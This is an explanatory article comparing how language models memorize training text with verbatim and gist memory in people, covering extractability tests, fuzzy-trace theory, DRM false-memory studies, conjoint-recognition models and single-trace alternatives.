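# Memorization and abstraction in language models, compared with verbatim and gist memory in people

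## What do "verbatim", "gist" and "memorization" mean?

Verbatim memory is memory for the exact form of something, such as the wording of a sentence, and gist memory is memory for its meaning. Psychologists developed this distinction to describe human memory, and researchers now apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous amounts of text. They can sometimes reproduce long passages of it word for word, but they also answer questions that don't appear in it.

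Someone who has just read the sentence "Maria left the milk on the counter overnight, and by morning it had turned sour" may be able to repeat it exactly, with "turned sour" rather than "gone off", using verbatim memory. A week later, the reader has probably forgotten the wording but may still remember that Maria's milk spoiled because it stood out all night. This is gist memory, and it is still about Maria and that one night. An abstraction is a representation of what many cases share, and it can be used without recalling any one of them. For example, a reader who has forgotten Maria too may still know that milk spoils in a warm room, and can apply that rule to cream at a picnic.

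Fuzzy-trace theory, the main psychological account of the verbatim–gist distinction, holds that people store both kinds of memory in parallel. Liu and Brainerd (2026) illustrate the distinction with a word list in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*. Someone with verbatim memory of reading "pine", "oak" and "willow" can reject "maple" as not on the list, but someone who remembers only the gist, that she read the names of a few trees, may well accept it.

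### How a model learns from text

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. The function takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and each has its own number because the function can work only on numbers. To write, the system picks a probable next token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

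A new model has random weights and makes worthless predictions. To improve them, a training program takes a passage from the collection, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and compares the predictions with what the passage actually contains. The measure of error is the loss. For a single token it is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next: about 0.1 if p was 90%, about 4.6 if p was 1%. For a passage of T tokens the program takes the average:

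L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and goes on to the next batch of passages. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) uses a line by Jane Austen as an example. After "There are few", training on that line raises the probability of "people", because that is the word Austen wrote. A Lemony Snicket novel continues the same three words with "sights", so training on it adjusts the same weights differently. Training doesn't store either sentence as a separate record. Whatever the model retains of Austen comes from many small adjustments, mixed with the adjustments from everything else.

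Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. It covers billions or trillions of examples and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model on a smaller set of material, such as a body of radiological images. These terms are used loosely, and some companies "continue pretraining" on models that others have already trained. But every such stage changes the weights, so any of them can leave text stored in the model.

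The same training procedure can produce both stored passages and general patterns because both lower the loss, and the loss formula doesn't distinguish between them. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, cut off after "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of". A reader who knows the book will supply "foolishness" from memory, while one who doesn't can still infer that the next word should be an opposite of "wisdom". A model could produce the word either way, and the loss would be identical if it gave the word the same probability.

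A model can lower its loss on some tokens only by storing them, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number, which nothing about English predicts. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is a clearer example, because he wrote it to be grammatical but meaningless. When Giorgio Franceschelli and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 on the sentence, the model gave "green" a probability of 20% after "Colorless" and gave every later word more than 90%. Thousands of nouns could grammatically follow "colorless green", and "ideas" makes little sense there, so the figures are hard to explain unless the model had retained that particular sentence.

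AI companies have resisted this way of talking. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI told it that weights are only "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships. Publishers replied with examples of near-identical output. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the Office quotes, point out that the patterns a model learns can be "highly abstract, highly specific, or anywhere in between", and that at the specific end the pattern is the memorized text. That seems right, and it means that something made of statistics can still contain a passage. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, likewise describes memorization as closely intertwined with generalization, which means correct behavior on cases outside the training data.

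### Weights and context

A model can also reproduce a passage that was not in its training data if the passage is in its context, the text that a user or program supplies when the model is used. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) says, in what it calls a slight oversimplification, that information from training is in the weights and information from the current input is in the activations, the temporary values that the model computes as it processes that input. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls these parametric memory and activation memory, respectively. Reading something in the context does not change the weights. The nearest human parallel is the difference between reciting a poem from memory and reading it off the page.

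People easily confuse copying with memory. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this mistake in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* with a deliberately silly experiment. They put 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it into the prompt of an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, and told it to repeat them. The model succeeded equally often with both sets, but someone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken the copying for memory.

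The same mistake can happen in more realistic cases. Many chatbots search the web before they answer. If asked which drama won at the 2024 Emmys, Claude can write search queries and receive the full text of the top results as part of its prompt. A word-for-word quotation from those results is not evidence of what the weights store. The same applies to a psychologist's memory test in which the experimenter types the study list into the prompt and then quizzes the model on it. Such a test may be worth running, but it measures how the model uses its context.

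*Latent learning* (2025) suggests that what a model stores in its weights during training may stay tied to the task or format in which the model learned it, while models use information in the context more flexibly. Applying a result about one kind of memory to the other therefore requires further argument.

### The 32-token test

To count what a model has memorized in its weights, researchers usually start from the definition in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model, prompted with p, produces s by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data include "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, the number is extractable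 with four words of context.

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 32 tokens of it (k = 32), produced the next 32 exactly. This is now a common working definition. In English prose, 32 tokens is roughly two dozen words. Biderman and colleagues checked only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence, because running all the training data through a model takes about a third as much compute as training it.

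The number 32 is a convention. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) lists earlier work that required 50 matching tokens after prompts of 50 to 500 tokens, so percentages from different studies can't be compared directly. The test also requires access to the training text. Developers of the leading models disclose little about what they trained on, and much of the exact counting has used open models such as the Pythia series, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights and are small by current standards.

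The definition requires only a match in form. Biderman and colleagues also compute a memorization score, the share of positions at which the model's token equals the true one, and two of their invented examples show that this score can be a poor guide to whether the meaning is preserved. In one, the true text after "The case defendant is" is "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud". A model that writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax" scores only 0.3, because the changed word order pushes most of the later words out of position. In the other, the model turns a patient called Jane Doe, a woman in the United States, into John Doe, a man in the United Kingdom. It gets the name, sex and country wrong but scores 0.7. As a measure of what the text discloses, the scores are in the wrong order, because the first output names the right person and the second does not.

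*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a looser criterion, approximate memorization, which allows a certain number of edits between the output and the original. This would treat Billy Bob's case more sensibly, though it still compares strings of characters, not their meanings.

Even as a measure of verbatim memory, the test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) adopt the 32-token definition in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* and ask whether every perfectly reproduced sequence is truly memorized. In one of their examples, a list begins "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model that has learned the pattern can continue the list correctly even if the list was not in its training data. Cooper and colleagues separate memorization, where the weights encode information about a particular sequence, from extraction, where a prompt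 gets the sequence out. A model may encode a passage that no prompt reliably elicits, so failure to extract it does not rule out memorization.

### Gist and generalization

A model that fails the 32-token test on a document may still have learned a lot from it. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often pick up facts and styles without memorizing verbatim any of the documents that contain them. If we call all of this "gist", the word covers both memory of what happened to Maria's milk and general knowledge of what happens to milk, two things the milk sentence separated.

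Moscovitch and Gilboa (2022), in *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?*, distinguish gist from schemas and semantic memory. They define gist as a summary of one particular event with most of the details gone, such as "Sam brought out the birthday cake". A schema is general knowledge of what happens at a typical birthday party, drawn from many parties. They reserve the term "semantic memory" for knowing what the words "birthday party" mean.

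Other psychologists use "gist" differently. In *Tracking the relation between gist and item memory*, Zeng, Tompary and colleagues (2021) taught 130 people the positions of six landmarks on a screen and later asked for each position and for the center of all six. They call memory for the center "gist". Over a month, it deteriorated less than memory for the positions. The center is a property of the set, not the meaning of any landmark in it, and Zeng and colleagues state that their usage differs from that of fuzzy-trace theory. Their finding is therefore not evidence about memory for the gist of a single sentence.

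The same ambiguity appears in work on language models. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, borrow "verbatim" and "gist" from psychology and explain gist as "semantic abstraction". They gave three models television dialogue without the speakers' names and asked who was talking. The "gist" prompt told the models to work from relationships, key events and personality traits, and not to retrieve the lines from memory. Accuracy fell by roughly 10%. But a model that recognizes a character by temperament is inferring the speaker from what it has learned about that character over many episodes. This differs from remembering what one scene was about, so the drop should not count as a measurement of gist memory in Liu and Brainerd's sense.

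The practical way to distinguish memory of a particular text from general knowledge is to ask what only that text could supply. Suppose a training sentence mentions that Maria left milk on the counter. If a model can identify what she left there when the answer isn't in its context, it has retained something from that sentence, whether or not it has kept the wording. If it can produce only the general fact that milk left out will spoil, it may never have been trained on the sentence. The distinction matters for medical records, because revealing a patient's details breaches privacy, while sharing general medical knowledge does not. A model could reveal those details even if it could not recite a single line of the record.

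Evidence can help answer several questions. How do psychologists separate verbatim from gist memory in people, when both can lead to the same correct answer? How much text do models store word for word, and how can anyone tell a stored passage from one that a good model would have predicted without storing it? When does training produce a rule instead of a collection of cases? Are wording and meaning stored in separate places in a brain or in a model? How do people and models compare on the same memory test? For practical reasons, developers and courts also want to know whether a company can remove a text from a model, including its meaning, and what a correct answer proves about what a model has learned. All of these questions bear on whether a distinction made for human memory helps to explain language models or only gives us familiar words for describing them.

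## How do psychologists tell verbatim memory from gist memory?

A correct answer on a memory test can come from either verbatim or gist memory. Suppose a woman has studied the earlier list with "pine", "oak" and "willow", and an experimenter asks her whether "oak" was on it. She may say yes because she remembers seeing the word, or because she remembers that the list was full of trees and thinks "oak" was probably on it. Psychologists separate these possibilities with foils, which are test items that did not appear on the list, such as "maple".

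Most research on verbatim and gist memory draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna began to develop around 1990. The theory combines several claims about how people store, retrieve and lose memories, some with much better evidence than others.

### What fuzzy-trace theory claims

According to Brainerd and Reyna's theory, a person who reads "oak" in a list of words stores two traces, or records, at the same time. The verbatim trace includes the word's spelling, font and color, and the gist trace includes its relation to the other words on the list. Brainerd and Reyna deny that people make gist out of verbatim memory, whereas many earlier psychologists had assumed that people take in the wording, extract the meaning and then discard the wording.

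Some support comes from words that people see too briefly to identify. If "doctor" flashes on a screen, they still respond faster to "nurse" a moment later, so they have picked up some of its meaning without being able to report the word. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who can't identify a word may still have a partial record of its form. With nonsense syllables, people remember form without meaning. They falsely recognize syllables that resemble the ones they studied, but this effect soon fades, whereas false recognition of words with similar meanings lasts.

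The theory also says that people retrieve the two traces separately. "Oak" is a good cue for the verbatim trace of "oak", while "maple" is a better cue for the gist. If the test item was on the list, either trace leads to a correct yes. If it is a foil with a similar meaning, the verbatim trace favors answering no, but the gist trace favors answering yes.

Verbatim traces also become inaccessible sooner than gist traces. Soon after an event, people's true memories depend largely on verbatim traces, while their false memories depend on gist, so a false memory can outlast a true one. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports data consistent with this prediction from three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds. This matters in court because, other things being equal, a truthful witness may be less consistent from one interview to the next than a witness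 with a false memory based on gist.

The last claim is that both kinds of memory improve during childhood, but gist memory takes longer to mature. A young child who doesn't notice that a list is about trees has less reason to accept "maple", so adults should make this kind of mistake more often than children. Psychologists call this pattern a developmental reversal.

The theory doesn't predict a reversal in every experiment. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, explains why some studies of false recognition found that errors rise with age, while others found that they fall or don't change. If the test encourages people to use gist, older children make more errors. If the test comes soon after study and encourages verbatim retrieval, they make fewer, because they are better at remembering what they saw. When both kinds of memory contribute, their improvements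 with age can cancel out. This explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers measure the two kinds of memory independently.

### Memory for sentences

In an experiment published in 1967, Jacqueline Sachs showed how quickly people forget wording. She played 24 recorded passages to 96 people. After each passage, they heard one test sentence and said whether it was identical to a sentence they had heard or changed, and if changed, whether in meaning or form. Some changes altered the meaning. Others kept the meaning but switched the sentence between active and passive or rearranged its words. *Asymmetry in the retention of content and surface linguistic information during reading* (Bordag, Opitz and Berulava, 2025) gives an example from this early research, in which "sought out the young inventor" became "sought the young inventor out".

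When tested immediately, people did well with every kind of sentence. After another 80 to 160 syllables of the passage (roughly 50 to 100 words), they could barely detect changes of form but still noticed changes of meaning. Sachs concluded that people keep the original form only as long as they need it to understand the sentence. But the same pattern would appear if people stored both traces at the start and lost the verbatim one faster, so her experiment can't show which account is right.

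In *Sentence Memory*, Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues had people read short texts, then tested them with the original sentences, paraphrases, inferences and new sentences at delays of up to four days. They found that different kinds of information decayed at different rates. Bordag and colleagues describe the three levels of their framework as the wording, the literal meaning of the text and a richer picture of the situation that draws on the reader's prior knowledge. In fuzzy-trace theory, the last two levels would count as gist.

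To find out whether people derive gist from verbatim memory, researchers can test whether remembering one goes with remembering the other. Reyna and Kiernan (1994), in *Development of Gist Versus Verbatim Memory in Sentence Recognition*, tested this in children, using sentences about spatial and linear relationships. In an invented example, a child hears "The cat is under the chair" and "The chair is in the kitchen". The child can infer that "The cat is in the kitchen" but never heard that sentence. If children built such inferences from stored sentences, those who recognized the original sentences should also be more likely to accept the inference as one they had heard.

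Reyna and Kiernan found no such link when they told the children to accept only the exact sentences. Recognition of the originals was statistically independent of false recognition of true inferences, and changes in the delay or the type of sentence raised one and lowered the other. In a second experiment, they told children to process the gist, and the link appeared.

Independence alone is not very strong evidence for separate traces, because two opposing effects could cancel out. An attentive child may store both traces well, which would tend to produce a positive correlation between accepting the original sentences and accepting the inferences. But good verbatim memory also helps a child reject the inferences, which would tend to produce a negative one. More persuasive evidence is that the relationship changes as the theory predicts. After a week, when few verbatim traces are accessible,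 people who accept the original sentences tend to accept the inferences too. When repetition and immediate testing strengthen verbatim memory, the relationship becomes negative.

### Remembering a word that was never there

Word lists produce much more striking errors. James Deese devised the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) paradigm in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. People study a list of words closely associated with "sleep", such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", but the list omits "sleep" itself. According to *The Deese/Roediger–McDermott (DRM) illusion in short-term memory*, people later recall or recognize the missing word about as often as the words they studied, and sometimes more often.

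Abadie and Rousselle (2023), in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, cite an experiment in which people accepted the missing words 81% of the time. Many don't feel that they are guessing. In some studies, participants say whether they "remember" the moment when a word appeared or merely "know" that it did. In one such study, the rate of "remember" judgments was 58% for missing words, as high as for real ones. A person may even say that "music" was the second word on a list that never contained it. Brainerd and Reyna call this phantom recollection. They attribute it to unusually strong gist. A dozen words all point to the same theme, and the missing word is an excellent cue for it. Gist usually produces only vague familiarity, but because it can also produce phantom recollection, vividness can't serve as the test of verbatim memory.

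Activation-monitoring theory is another explanation of the illusion, besides fuzzy-trace theory. *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception* describes this theory, which treats memory as a network of connected concepts. Hearing "bed" partly activates "sleep", and so does hearing "rest". By the end of the list "sleep" is highly active, and people can mistake that activation for a memory of hearing the word. The two theories are compatible, since someone could both activate "sleep" and notice what the list is about.

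The lists have also provided much of the evidence for developmental reversals. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review, cites many studies in which young adults had more false memories than children. It also describes one in which 11-year-olds had more than 6-year-olds, both immediately and two or three days later.

Abadie and Rousselle gave lists of eight related words to children aged 8 to 10 and to young adults, and tested them after only a few seconds. The adults falsely recognized 47% of related words that had not been on the lists, and the children 42%. These rates are similar, but the underlying processes seem to have differed more. The researchers estimated that phantom recollection accounted for half of the adults' false memories and only 16% of the children's.

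These reversals are evidence that memory doesn't simply get more accurate with age, but fuzzy-trace theory isn't the only theory that can explain them. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* describes a rival, associative-activation theory, which attributes the same trend to children's growing knowledge and increasingly automatic processing. An older child has stronger links between "bed" and "sleep", so a list that includes "bed" activates the missing word "sleep" more strongly.

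### Conjoint recognition, step by step

An ordinary recognition test gives only one acceptance rate for each type of item, which isn't enough to separate verbatim retrieval, gist and guessing. In 1999, Brainerd, Reyna and A. H. Mojardín introduced conjoint recognition, which provides more information. As Stahl and Klauer (2008) describe it, people study a list and then take a test containing old items ("oak"), foils related in meaning ("maple") and unrelated foils ("spoon"). One group must accept only old items, another only related foils, and a third both.

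A person who sees "maple" might respond in several ways, depending on what she retrieves:

| What "maple" brings to mind | Accept only old items | Accept only related foils | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing "oak" and "pine", but not "maple" | No | Yes | Yes |
| A vague memory of trees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A false recollection of seeing "maple" | Yes | No | Yes |

The top row is recollection rejection, in which verbatim memory of the real words exposes the foil. Let R be its probability, and let P be the probability of phantom recollection when recollection rejection fails. Let X be the share of foils that people accept because of vague gist or a guess. If people guess equally often under all three instructions, the acceptance rates for related foils are:

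Only old items: (1 − R)P + X

Only related foils: R + X

Both: R + (1 − R)P + X

Subtracting the first rate from the last gives R, and subtracting the second from the last gives (1 − R)P. Suppose the groups accept 50%, 45% and 65% of related foils. Then R is 15%, and phantom recollection accounts for 20% of all responses to these foils, so P is 20/85, or about 24%. The remaining 30%, X, comes from vague gist and guessing. Guessing may differ between groups, so researchers estimate it from unrelated foils such as "spoon".

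According to Abadie and Rousselle, Brainerd and his colleagues applied the method to DRM lists and attributed 75% of false recognition of the missing words to phantom recollection and 24% to vague gist. The method has the drawback of needing three groups of participants.

Stahl and Klauer therefore introduced a simplified version that needs only one. Participants see the same three types of item and call each one "old", "similar" or "new". The model has two parameters for old items: Vₜ, the probability that an old item brings back its verbatim trace, and Gₜ, the probability that it brings back the gist if verbatim retrieval fails. Vᵣ and Gᵣ are the corresponding probabilities for similar foils. Two more parameters describe guessing. Someone who retrieves nothing guesses with probability b that the item belongs with the studied material, and otherwise calls it "new". Someone who retrieves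 only the gist, or who has made that guess, answers "old" with probability a and otherwise "similar".

For an old item, the probabilities of the three answers are:

P("old") = Vₜ + (1 − Vₜ)Gₜa + (1 − Vₜ)(1 − Gₜ)ba

P("similar") = (1 − Vₜ)Gₜ(1 − a) + (1 − Vₜ)(1 − Gₜ)b(1 − a)

P("new") = (1 − Vₜ)(1 − Gₜ)(1 − b)

If Vₜ = 0.4, Gₜ = 0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, verbatim retrieval contributes 0.4 to the probability of correctly answering "old". Gist contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18, and guessing contributes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.036. The total is 0.616, so more than a third of the correct answers would come from people who did not remember the word itself. The probabilities of answering "similar" and "new" are 0.144 and 0.24.

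For a similar foil, verbatim retrieval leads to the answer "similar", because the person remembers the real words and can tell that this is not one of them:

P("old") = (1 − Vᵣ)Gᵣa + (1 − Vᵣ)(1 − Gᵣ)ba

P("similar") = Vᵣ + (1 − Vᵣ)Gᵣ(1 − a) + (1 − Vᵣ)(1 − Gᵣ)b(1 − a)

P("new") = (1 − Vᵣ)(1 − Gᵣ)(1 − b)

With Vᵣ = 0.1, Gᵣ = 0.5 and the same guessing parameters, people falsely call the foil "old" 32.4% of the time. Raising Vᵣ to 0.4 lowers that rate to 21.6%, while raising Gᵣ to 0.8 instead increases it to about 45%, which matches the opposite effects the theory describes.

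Researchers have to work in the other direction, from answers to parameters. Unrelated foils reveal the guessing: people call them "old" with probability ba and "similar" with probability b(1 − a). In the example these are 0.12 and 0.08, which give b = 0.2 and a = 0.6. The equations for old items then simplify to

Vₜ = P("old") − [a/(1 − a)] × P("similar")

or 0.616 − 1.5 × 0.144 = 0.4, the value the example began with.

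This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who remember the gist prefer "old" to "similar" as strongly as people do when they respond to unrelated foils. Suppose they actually choose "old" 70% of the time, not 60%. The formula then puts Vₜ at about 0.475 when the true value is 0.4, so it counts some gist memory as verbatim memory. Several research teams avoid the problem by using separate guessing parameters for the two situations, which makes the model harder to estimate.

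### Does the simplified test work?

The basic version uses six parameters to fit only six independent proportions, since the proportions of the three possible answers to each type of item must add up to 100%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the model is right. Liu and Brainerd looked for better evidence in 26 articles covering 176 experimental conditions. They obtained the raw data and fitted one version of the model to all of it, because estimates from different versions aren't comparable.

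If the parameters measure two kinds of memory, the two gist estimates should rise and fall together across conditions, and so should the two verbatim estimates. The gist estimates did (correlation 0.71), and verbatim and gist estimates for old items were almost unrelated (−0.08). But the two verbatim estimates correlated at only 0.34, and the main factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together, put them in different groups. Vₜ correlated much more strongly with the guessing parameter a (−0.71). Some of that correlation could be an artifact, because the formula for Vₜ subtracts more when a is higher, so any error in a shifts Vₜ in the opposite direction.

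Liu and Brainerd also asked whether the estimates respond to changes that should affect one kind of memory more than the other. The table gives their averages across conditions:

| Change | Vₜ | Vᵣ | Gₜ | Gᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak to strong links in meaning | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.30 → 0.58 | 0.22 → 0.67 |
| One presentation to several | 0.63 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
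| Test after minutes to test after 12 hours or more | 0.46 → 0.28 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.39 → 0.32 | 0.57 → 0.42 |
| Full to divided attention | 0.58 → 0.47 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.50 → 0.47 | 0.69 → 0.60 |
| Ages 18–35 to over 59 | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.19 → 0.11 | 0.53 → 0.55 | 0.56 → 0.55 |

The clearest result is that gist estimates rise sharply when a list contains several items from the same category, such as animals or tools, instead of one, while verbatim memory for old items hardly changes. In one study with pictures, however, more pictures per category reduced both verbatim estimates. Older adults have lower verbatim estimates than younger adults but almost identical gist estimates. The effects of delay are also in the predicted direction, though the estimates come from only two conditions at each interval.

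The evidence on repetition is less clear. The theory predicts that repetition strengthens both kinds of memory, but verbatim memory more. Work with the original test found that gist memory peaks after fewer repetitions than verbatim memory. In all three studies that used the simplified test, repetition greatly increased Vₜ, and Stahl and Klauer found no effect on either gist parameter. In the averages across studies, however, Gₜ rises slightly more than Vₜ. Those averages combine studies with different materials and participants, so comparisons within each study are a better guide, although there are only three such studies.

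Liu and Brainerd's main reservation is that the simplified test makes recollection rejection harder. When they refitted the data, Vᵣ, the estimate of recollection rejection, averaged only 0.10 and was exactly zero in 44% of cases. With the original test, the estimate was zero in only 52 of 609 conditions. Even among conditions with DRM-style lists and no long delay, it was zero in 31% of cases with the simplified test and 12% with the original. They suspect that asking "Is this old?" encourages people to search for a verbatim memory that would justify a "no", whereas a choice of three labels does not. To test this, they propose offering the labels one at a time.

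Vᵣ can be meaningful even when it is low. In one experiment by Stahl and Klauer, it was 0.72 when foils such as "couch" were tested immediately after the corresponding old item, "sofa", and 0.05 when they were tested before it. But Liu and Brainerd conclude that the parameter's validity is still an open question. The basic model also can't account for phantom recollection unless researchers fix another parameter or collect extra judgments, which is a serious limitation for studies of DRM lists.

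### How much wording survives

Sachs's result encouraged the belief that people lose the exact wording of ordinary text almost as soon as they understand it, which is a stronger claim than fuzzy-trace theory requires. Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, tested this belief with 41 students. They read 32 pages (3,772 words) of a popular book about the brain, believing that they were judging its quality as a textbook. They then took a surprise test. For each page, they saw two versions that differed in one unimportant word, such as *gegenwärtiges* or *momentanes*, both German for "current", and chose the one they had read. Half the students had read each version, so a general preference for one of the words can't explain the results.

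Guessing would produce 50% correct, so Kuhbandner doubled the percentage correct and subtracted 100 to estimate the percentage of words people remembered. Immediately after reading, the estimate was 20.9%, which corresponds to about 60% correct on the test. This is strong evidence that people remember some wording after a single reading, even when the words are incidental and the readers aren't trying to learn them.

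The evidence that verbatim memory survives a week is much weaker. The estimate was 7.3%, or fewer than 54% correct, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.035, which would not have been significant in a two-tailed test. Half of those pages had also appeared in the first test, where the students saw both versions, so a correct choice might reflect memory of that test rather than of the original reading. For the pages first tested after a week, the estimate was 7.2% and the p-value was 0.083.

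For answers that students described as guesses, the estimate was 9.8% immediately and 9.3% a week later. Kuhbandner interprets this as unconscious verbatim memory with no forgetting. But the immediate test covered the first half of the chapter, and the new pages tested a week later came from the second half, so, as he acknowledges, differences in difficulty could have hidden some forgetting. Most of his findings are still compatible with fuzzy-trace theory, which says that verbatim traces become inaccessible faster than gist traces, not that they vanish. A fall from 20.9% to 7.3% might reflect that faster loss, but the experiment didn't measure gist, so there is no rate to compare it with.

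An earlier experiment by Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg (2010) also found more memory for wording than the standard view allowed. *Emotional Nuance Enhances Verbatim Retention of Written Materials* (Kim, Van Lancker Sidtis and Sidtis, 2021) reports that people who looked at pictures from a children's book while listening to the story could later distinguish clauses they had heard from paraphrases. Kuhbandner notes that listeners even reproduced some of the original phrasing when reporting what they had heard. Bordag and colleagues add that the experiment found memory for wording lasting longer in natural settings than psychologists had assumed, and they cite an older study in which students recognized the exact wording of sentences from a university lecture.

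A sentence's social function also seems to affect how well people remember its wording. Kim and colleagues cite work showing that people remember the wording of jokes, sarcasm and personal criticism particularly well. In their study, 15 people read transcripts of emotional and neutral stories, and recognized excerpts from the emotional ones better. This result is weaker evidence about verbatim memory than the paper's title suggests, because the foils came from stories the participants had not read. Someone who remembered only that a story was about a marriage proposal could reject an excerpt about something else. A test of memory for wording needs foils that keep the meaning but change the words, like those Gurevich and Kuhbandner used.

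Retention of wording also differs between readers. Bordag and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 64 native German speakers and 64 people who learned German as a second language. The native speakers remembered the content of stories better. The second-language readers looked longer at sentences that had switched between active and passive voice, which suggests that they remembered more of the original form. The researchers suggest that second-language readers rely more on the surface of the text because they process grammar less automatically. The results fit the idea that people can retain more wording without retaining more meaning.

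### Errors that gist doesn't explain

Some false memories come from later suggestions rather than a shared theme. For example, a witness sees a car stop at a stop sign, then reads a question that mentions a yield sign, and later reports having seen a yield sign. Schooler argues that fuzzy-trace theory does little to explain this misinformation effect. The witness may have verbatim traces of both the stop sign and the words "yield sign", and the gist, a traffic sign at a corner, fits both. The difference between verbatim and gist memory therefore can't explain which sign the witness reports.

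Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that misinformation should make people accept the suggested item more often and the original less often, and that the first effect should be larger. But Schooler points out that any theory in which the original memory and the suggestion coexist predicts the same thing. Fuzzy-trace theory also makes no clear prediction about how the effect should change with age, because older children have better verbatim memory for both the event and the suggestion. Schooler and Elizabeth Loftus had proposed an alternative, in which children become less likely to accept misinformation as they grow up, but more likely to remember it if they do accept it.

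This leads him to distinguish false memories from "fuzzy" ones. A person who accepts "maple" has an accurate but incomplete memory of a list of trees, while the witness has formed a new memory of something that didn't happen. The distinction seems sound for vague gist but is harder to apply to phantom recollection, where a person reports details of an event that never took place.

Brainerd and Reyna extended their methods to misinformation with a version of conjoint recognition that separates loss of the original item from acceptance of the suggested one. Schooler agrees that this could be useful, but objects that both effects would still concern verbatim memory. A later experiment, in *False memories and fuzzy-trace theory*, was a better test of the theory because it misled people about the gist of an event as well as its details. As a hypothetical example, suggesting that a friendly conversation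 was an argument would conflict with the gist, unlike suggesting the yield sign. But most studies of misinformation have altered only details, so Schooler's objection still applies to them.

Schooler thinks fuzzy-trace theory explains a different error much better, one he helped discover. People who describe a face in words are often worse at recognizing it afterwards. According to the theory, this may be because putting a face into words shifts people toward gist, which is of little use when every face in the test fits the same description. Schooler had first assumed that the description created a false memory that competed with the real one. But later results showed that the quality of the description didn't predict who made mistakes, and that describing one face could impair recognition of another.

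### One trace or two?

A more fundamental challenge is that a single kind of trace might be enough. In Douglas Hintzman's model MINERVA 2, every experience leaves its own trace, a list of features. A test item activates each trace in proportion to the cube of their similarity, so close matches count for far more than distant ones. The sum of the activations measures how familiar the item is.

A simplified calculation shows how this could produce the DRM illusion. Suppose that people study 12 words, including "bed", each with a similarity of 0.6 to "sleep" and 0.4 to each of the other words. "Sleep" gets a familiarity of 12 × 0.6³, or about 2.6. "Bed" matches its own trace perfectly and gets 1 + 11 × 0.4³, or about 1.7. The unstudied word is therefore more familiar than a studied one, although the model has stored no separate gist. If the trace of "bed" then disappears, the familiarity of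 "bed" falls to about 0.7, but that of "sleep" falls only to about 2.4. Memory for the theme is more durable because it depends on many traces.

Frederik Aust's dissertation describes MINERVA 2 as a candidate single-process model and includes a chapter on explaining verbatim and gist memory by the familiarity of stored examples. Christoph Stahl, who helped create the simplified conjoint-recognition test, co-wrote that chapter, so using the test evidently doesn't commit a researcher to the view that people store separate verbatim and gist traces. The test's equations assume that verbatim and gist retrieval are separate, so they can't prove that the mind contains separate traces.

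Recollection rejection is harder to explain with a model that relies on familiarity alone. In such a model, testing "sofa" just before "couch" should make "couch" more familiar, and so more likely to be mistaken for a studied word, yet people become much better at recognizing that it is only similar to one. MINERVA 2 may be able to explain this, because it can also retrieve the content of the traces that an item activates. A person could retrieve "sofa", compare it with "couch" and notice the mismatch. But the model then uses memory in two ways, even if it still has one kind of trace, so it differs much less from fuzzy-trace theory.

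Defenders of fuzzy-trace theory also argue that it predicted developmental reversals in advance, whereas a simulation that researchers adjust to fit known results explains them only after the fact. The theory deserves some credit for its successful predictions. Its defenders also cite evidence that aging, delay and links in meaning affect verbatim and gist estimates differently. This evidence is less decisive, because a single trace can hold features of both form and meaning, and people could lose the features of form faster or rely more on those of meaning. Behavior alone can't settle whether the brain stores verbatim and gist memory in different places.

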